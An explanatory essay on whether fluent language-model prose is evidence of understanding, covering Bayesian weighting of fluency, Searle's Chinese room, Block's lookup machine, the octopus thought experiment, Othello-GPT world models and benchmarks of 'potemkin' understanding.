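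The account of line breaks in Haiku has passed a demanding test of this kind, since researchers used it to find a string of characters that disrupted the model's count. For a comparable success with the paragraph about tea and milk, a researcher would first write down how often she expects the model to recommend milk after a particular internal change, and which of its reasons she expects to change too. She would then test her prediction on new questions, against the guesses of someone who had only read a hundred of the model's paragraphs.

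## What fluent prose shows about understanding

A model's paragraph on whether to pour the tea or the milk first can be so clear that a reader concludes the model understands the subject. People who argue about such conclusions often use the word "understand" in different senses:

- *Grasp of meaning* is knowing what "tea" and "pour" mean, including what they refer to and how they relate to words such as "drink" and "spill".
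- *A usable model of the subject* represents a situation well enough to answer new questions, such as where the tea will go if the cup is cracked.
- *Reliable application* is the ability to use an idea correctly in different tasks. Someone who can define stewed tea should also be able to recognise it and explain how to avoid it.
- *Conscious comprehension* is the experience of understanding, as when a confusing sentence suddenly makes sense.

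A person or machine can have some of these without the others. A car's navigation system has a usable model of the roads, though hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. A student can feel sure she understands a proof but be unable to use it.

### How much fluency counts for

Fluent prose is evidence of understanding only as far as a writer is more likely to produce it with understanding than without:

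new odds = old odds × (chance of fluent prose with understanding / chance without it)

Suppose a model that understood a subject would write fluently about it 95% of the time, and a model that didn't would do so 90% of the time (both figures are invented). A reader who starts out thinking it equally likely that a model does or doesn't understand the subject, and then sees it write fluently, should raise her probability that it understands from 50% to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. Fluent prose is weak evidence of understanding in this example because either model would probably produce it.

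Fluent prose can be strong evidence that a human writer understands the subject. Suppose people who understand tax law write a good page about it 60% of the time, and everyone else does so 5% of the time. If the odds that a writer understands tax law start out even, a good page raises them to 12 to 1, or about 92%. Most people can't write convincingly about tax law without learning some. A language model has learned from a vast amount of prose about tax law, so it could be much more likely than a person to write a good page without understanding the subject.

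Each additional paragraph of the model's prose probably adds less evidence of understanding than the first, because a model that can write one fluent paragraph without understanding can probably write ten. If the paragraphs were independent evidence, ten would raise the probability that the model understands from 50% to 63%, so the actual increase is probably smaller.

Readers don't seem to make this adjustment reliably. In experiments that the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer published in 2006, people judged authors to be less intelligent when the text used needlessly long words or when it was printed in a font that was hard to read. A font has nothing to do with an author's intelligence, so readers were apparently treating ease of reading as a sign of it. When the text was hard to read for an obvious and irrelevant reason, they overcorrected. Someone who knows that chatbots write smoothly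 about everything might similarly discount good prose, or discount it too much.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read them with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Neither study measured whether readers thought the writer understood anything, but both suggest that the form of a text affects how competent its source seems.

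### Searle's room, Block's machine and the octopus

The philosopher John Searle published the most famous argument against computer understanding in 1980. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook, written in English, for manipulating Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle follows the rules and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so he concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because its rules concern only the shapes of symbols and shapes alone don't give symbols a meaning.

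Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of the system. The whole room might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands the language although none of her neurons does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and leave the room, and that he would then be the whole system but still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some critics think he would be running a second mind whose understanding he couldn't report, which Searle found absurd. It is hard to know how far to trust intuitions about this case, because if the rulebook were a large language model, he would need centuries to work out a single token by hand.

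Searle's argument applies to any program, however it is organised, so nothing researchers find inside a language model could refute it. It also concerns only some kinds of understanding, since a room that answered every question correctly would pass any test of reliable application.

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block gave a reason to look inside a system. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It could pass as a person for an hour, but it only looks things up. Any intelligence in its answers belongs to the people who compiled the conversations. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, as well as on the behaviour itself.

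Nobody could build such a machine. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each step, a table of 100-token conversations would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, but the size of the table shows that real language models can't write as they do by storing every conversation. They must use something more compact, though that could still be a large collection of shallow rules.

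In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a language model trained only on words has no way to learn meaning, which they define as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, usually about something outside language. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages without ever seeing what they refer to. It then cuts the cable and pretends to be one of them. It does well enough at small talk, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

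In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, which wrote useless replies. A current chatbot would give sensible advice, which counts against their prediction about bears. But this is an imperfect test, because the octopus had read only two people's messages, while a chatbot's training data contains a great deal about bears and probably includes the octopus paper. The chatbot's advice also doesn't refute their definition of meaning, since they could say it makes sense only because a reader connects it to real bears.

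Philosophers who think a word's meaning consists largely of its connections to other words would reject the definition. On their view, part of understanding "bachelor" is knowing how it relates to "man" and "unmarried", and a model might learn those relations from text alone. Many current models also learn from images, which the octopus never saw.

### Language without thought

Kyle Mahowald and colleagues, in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), argue that fluency shows *formal competence*, which is command of the rules and patterns of a language, but not *functional competence*, which is the ability to use the language to accomplish things in the world. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) counts word forms, sentence structure and word meanings as formal, so even formal competence includes some grasp of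 meaning. Fluent prose is excellent evidence of formal competence, because a writer without it would make errors in almost every paragraph.

The distinction between language and thought comes partly from neuroscience. The human brain has a network that supports language but not logical or social reasoning. As the essay *Large Language Models* (2023) explains, some people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can still compose music, solve logic puzzles and reason about what others are thinking. If people can still think after losing language, fluent language might also be possible without much thought.

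*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in an adult brain don't show that language and thought developed separately. Language may also influence thought in ways that tests of people with aphasia don't measure. And the brain evidence can't show how a language model is organised, since nobody builds models with one part for language and another for thought. The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more direct evidence that language and thought can separate in a model, because the model could still write fluently after it lost most of its silent reasoning.

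In 2023, Mahowald and colleagues thought that models had largely mastered formal competence, but that consistent functional competence was harder to achieve and often required more than training on word prediction. Models have since improved a great deal at functional tasks. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) tested reasoning models on short stories from psychological tests, in which they had to explain why people said what they did. The models made no mistakes on lies, pretend play, jokes, white lies or misunderstandings. Some failed on a double bluff, in which someone tells the truth and expects not to be believed. They considered the correct explanation but chose another that also made some sense. Psychologists have used stories of this kind since the 1990s, so similar ones may have been in the models' training data. But good performance on them is still much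 better evidence of social reasoning than a well-written paragraph about it.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use evidence from inside models to argue that the models are more than approximations of Block's machine. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect, and they distinguish three levels. *Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of one thing. *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts to form facts and tracks changes. *Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule.

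Some researchers cite features that respond to one thing in many forms as evidence of conceptual understanding. One such feature, in Claude 3 Sonnet, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Another, found in later work, responds to the word "eye" in several languages, the colon in the smiley ":)" and lines of computer code that draw an eye. A lookup table would need a separate entry for each of these forms.

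Beckmann and Queloz require the feature to respond to the right things and to reach its strongest activations only for the bridge, because otherwise it might represent bridges or landmarks in general. It should also affect what the model writes, as the bridge feature did when researchers increased its activation. Finally, the model must be able to be wrong, because someone who has a concept can misapply it. Some philosophers think that an internal state can be wrong about something if it has the function of representing something else, and that training can give it such a function, but this is more controversial than the experiments.

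#### A game board inside a model

The main evidence that models can understand the state of the world comes from Othello, a two-player board game with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the other colour. One move can change much of the board, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

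In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves such as "E3, D3, C5". The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model learned to continue the lists with legal moves. The researchers also left out all games with a particular opening, a quarter of all possible games. The model still produced legal moves in those games, which memorised games can't explain.

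The researchers then used probes to look for the board in the model's activations. Linear probes failed to find which squares held black discs and which held white. Probes with an extra layer succeeded, with error rates as low as 1.7%, but a probe that powerful might have computed part of the answer itself. Neel Nanda and colleagues resolved this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) by looking for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The model represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes for this distinction worked almost perfectly.

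Both teams also edited the model's internal representation of the board, for example by changing a disc from one player's to the other's. The model then chose moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. So the model was using the representation, and for Othello it had at least part of a usable model of its subject. But an Othello board is an unusually easy subject, with 64 squares, three possible states for each and no hidden information.

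In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a model relies on the board when it learns something new. They gave every board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained the model further on a few examples, and tested it on others. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position. Over many sets of labels, it should also usually treat different positions differently. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

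| Transformer | Treats the same board alike | Tells different boards apart |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Earlier training on Othello moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Learning to make legal moves gave the transformer no advantage on the first measure and made it worse on the second. When the researchers trained models to draw the board, the Mamba models, which have a different design, often drew a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. They had recovered enough of the board to make legal moves, the task they had first been trained on.

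These results are consistent with the earlier ones, because a model's internal representation of the board can affect its next move even if the model doesn't use it to learn other tasks. But people usually expect understanding to help with other tasks too. Someone who knows where the discs are can say who is winning as easily as she can name a legal move.

#### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit, but he couldn't explain why orbits had that shape. Isaac Newton explained it with a law of gravitation that also applied to many other problems:

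F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The force *F* depends on the two masses, *m₁* and *m₂*, and the distance between them, *r*. (*G* is a constant.)

The researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its tokens were coordinates, so it was not a language model. Its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

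The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force on a planet. Its predictions were poor, so they used a program that searches for formulas to find the law those predictions implied. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the researchers applied the same program to a comparison model that had direct access to the masses, velocities and positions, it recovered Newton's law every time.

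The comparison may be somewhat unfair. If the sun is much heavier than a planet, the planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the transformer may not have had enough information to work out that mass. But the orbits did show the distance, and three of the five formulas leave it out. Like Kepler, the transformer could predict orbits extremely well without finding the principle behind them, and a language model could similarly write fluently about gravity without having found that principle. The experiment doesn't show that large language models fail in this way, especially since Newton's law appears many times in their training data.

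#### A rule for adding around a circle

Some small transformers do learn a general rule. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a one-layer model that Nanda and others trained to add numbers that wrap around after 112, as hours wrap around after 12 on a clock. In this arithmetic, 55 + 71 is 126, which wraps around to 13.

The model first memorised its training examples. It soon got them all right, but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. When the researchers examined the model, they found that it was treating numbers as angles and combining them with formulas from trigonometry:

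cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

Turning through the angle for 55 and then the angle for 71 ends at the same point on the circle as turning through the angle for 13, so the wrapping happens automatically. But a cosine is almost flat near its peak, so this method scores 12 and 14 nearly as high as 13. The model got a precise answer by repeating the calculation on circles that turn at different speeds, because the wrong answers score high on some circles but low on others.

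Block's machine could only get a sum right if it was in its table, but this model could get new sums right because it had replaced a list of answers with a procedure. The result depended on penalising large weights during training, which tended to remove what the model had memorised. Most abilities of a large model are also much harder than addition to reduce to one rule.

### Many mechanisms in one model

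Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix of mechanisms", from word-for-word memory to general rules, all running at once, and they don't conclude that it understands things as people do. Othello-GPT tracks the board, but it also has simple rules for particular situations and neurons that register how far the game has gone. Nanda and colleagues found hints that it uses other methods late in the game, perhaps because simpler methods work when few squares are left.

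A model can also make reasoning errors even when it contains a mechanism that reasons correctly. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly judges whether a conclusion follows from two premises, whatever the premises are about. But other parts of the model respond to whether the statements are plausible, and they can override this circuit, making the model less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd. People make this mistake too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at noticing a misleading shortcut and replacing it with a principle.

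Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memory from reasoning by looking for weights that hardly affect a model's predictions on average because they matter only for a few texts. Removing those weights made the model much worse at reciting passages and answering questions from memory, but it could still reason logically and answer questions about a passage it had been given. The same fluent answer can therefore depend mostly on recall or mostly on a reusable method, and a reader can't tell which.

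Even a simple fact may involve separate mechanisms. According to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, Anthropic found that Claude has one mechanism for the knowledge that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one for confirming that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Josh Batson of Anthropic, speaking to MIT Technology Review, compared a model to a book that recommends pizza on one page and pasta on another, where it makes no sense to ask which the book really prefers.

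If this is right, one correct answer about bananas is weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a person, because we expect a person to agree that bananas are yellow however we ask. But the news report gives no measure of how separate the mechanisms are or how often they disagree. A model with two unconnected mechanisms could also be right every time if training had made both accurate.

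### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues measured how often models define a concept correctly but make mistakes when using it. They argue that an exam can test people with only a few questions because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and her own poems wrong. So if a person can define a haiku correctly, we assume she can also recognise one.

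"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" calls a set of questions a *keystone* if only a person who understands the concept could answer them all correctly. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still misunderstands the concept. The term comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real villages. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but when it completed a poem in that form, its words didn't rhyme, and it then correctly judged that they didn't.

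The researchers tested seven models from the time of GPT-4o on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly in 94.2% of cases. When their definitions were correct, the researchers also asked them to classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones:

| Task | Reported "potemkin rate" | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 28% |
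| Writing | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate, for classification, is twice the share of wrong answers because a model could get half of the classifications right by guessing. A critical post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, halves all three rates, but the paper doubled only the first.

The post's other criticisms are better. Students often memorise a definition that they can't apply, so a correct definition isn't a very good keystone even for people. The researchers also didn't give the same tasks to people, although they published examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. Without a human score, the results show a large gap between defining and using a concept, but not that the gap is unique to machines.

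Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write examples and later judge whether those examples were correct. GPT-4o was inconsistent in about a third of cases, and o3-mini, which was trained to reason before answering, in fewer than 2%. This kind of inconsistency is therefore not a fixed property of language models.

Nobody seems to have repeated the test of 32 concepts on newer models. The closest follow-up, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), adapts it to a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Beckmann and Queloz had treated these puzzles as a test of whether models can find new principles after training, and reported that models typically struggled with them. By 2026 the leading models had nearly mastered the standard version.

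Beger and colleagues tested five models on 400 puzzles: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. Besides solving each puzzle, the models had to write a program for its rule, judge five examples, create a new example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to an input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84 to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way. The five models passed all the additional tasks on only 21 to 58% of puzzles, which was 25 to 52 percentage points below each model's score for solving them in the usual way.

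Some of that drop is arithmetic. A model that passed each of five tasks 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. Chance also played a part, since GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both. Most models also ran with little reasoning effort. However, arithmetic doesn't explain why the models often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program.

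On 50 new puzzles, the models passed every task only 1 to 8% of the time. The researchers kept a puzzle only if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it, but they didn't test people on the additional tasks. So the results show that newer models still usually fail to use a new rule in several ways, but not how much worse they do than people.

A wrong answer is more informative if researchers can predict it. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) took a set of scientific problems and changed one condition in each so that the standard method no longer applied. In an invented example, the original problem calls for a formula that holds for slow, smooth flow, and the altered version makes the flow turbulent. The researchers calculated in advance the number a model would get if it used the standard method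 anyway.

In the clearest case, seven of the nine model configurations gave exactly that number. This is good evidence that they applied a familiar method without checking whether it fitted, since a random mistake would hardly ever give the same figure. When a change took a problem outside the range where the method works, models solved only 42% of cases. Letting them reason first reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them. In one kind of mistake, which closely resembles a potemkin, a model correctly described a quantity in its comments as an average over a layer but used it in the calculation as a flow through the surface.

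### Work that a program can check

A proof written for a program such as Lean is a very different kind of evidence from good prose, because the program accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. Language models can now write such proofs, and once the program accepts one, we can know the theorem is true without deciding whether the model understood it. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant, because the program would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

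A verified proof can also be much stronger evidence of mathematical ability than an essay. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model with a good grasp of a subject would prove a hard theorem 20% of the time and a model without it 1% of the time. If the odds that a model had a good grasp were even, a proof would raise them to 20 to 1, or about 95%. The ratio should be large for a theorem that is new and hard to prove by chance. Block's table would not contain a proof that nobody had written.

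A model might make a thousand attempts at a proof and keep the one that the proof-checking program accepts. This would be useful for mathematics, but the model would have succeeded only 0.1% of the time. A simple search can also find some proofs by trying many combinations of steps. To judge how reliably a model can apply an idea, one has to know how many attempts it made and how similar the problem was to its training data. Skill at proofs is also weak evidence that the model can judge a legal argument or comfort a friend, tasks where no program can check the result.

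### What interpretability can test

Interpretability is best suited to finding out whether a model has a usable representation of its subject. Researchers can look for a representation of a board, a location or a character's beliefs, change it, and see whether the model's answers change to match. They also need to try several tasks, because Othello-GPT's representation of the board affected its moves, but the transformers that Vafa and colleagues trained failed to use the board for anything else.

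Whether researchers can test a model's grasp of meaning depends on what meaning is. If it consists of connections among concepts, researchers can look for those connections inside the model. The features for smallness that Anthropic found active in English, French and Chinese are evidence of such connections. If meaning requires a connection between the word "tea" and actual tea, researchers also have to consider how the model learned the word and whether it has any contact with the world beyond text. Its activations alone can't show either. Communicative intent is even harder to test. A model can represent "rabbit" before it writes the word, but nobody has shown that it intends to make a reader think of a rabbit.

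Researchers learn whether a model applies knowledge reliably mainly through ordinary testing, since only repeated trials show how often it gets things right. Examining the model's internals can help explain its failures. If researchers found that a model chose a formula based on the wording of a problem, without representing the conditions under which the formula holds, they could predict new cases where it would fail.

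If understanding means conscious comprehension, interpretability can show at most whether a model has the features that some theory of consciousness requires. The J-space resembles the shared workspace in one such theory, but that theory may be wrong. If Searle was right, a program could use such a workspace perfectly without understanding anything, and no experiment on its activations would reveal the lack of understanding.
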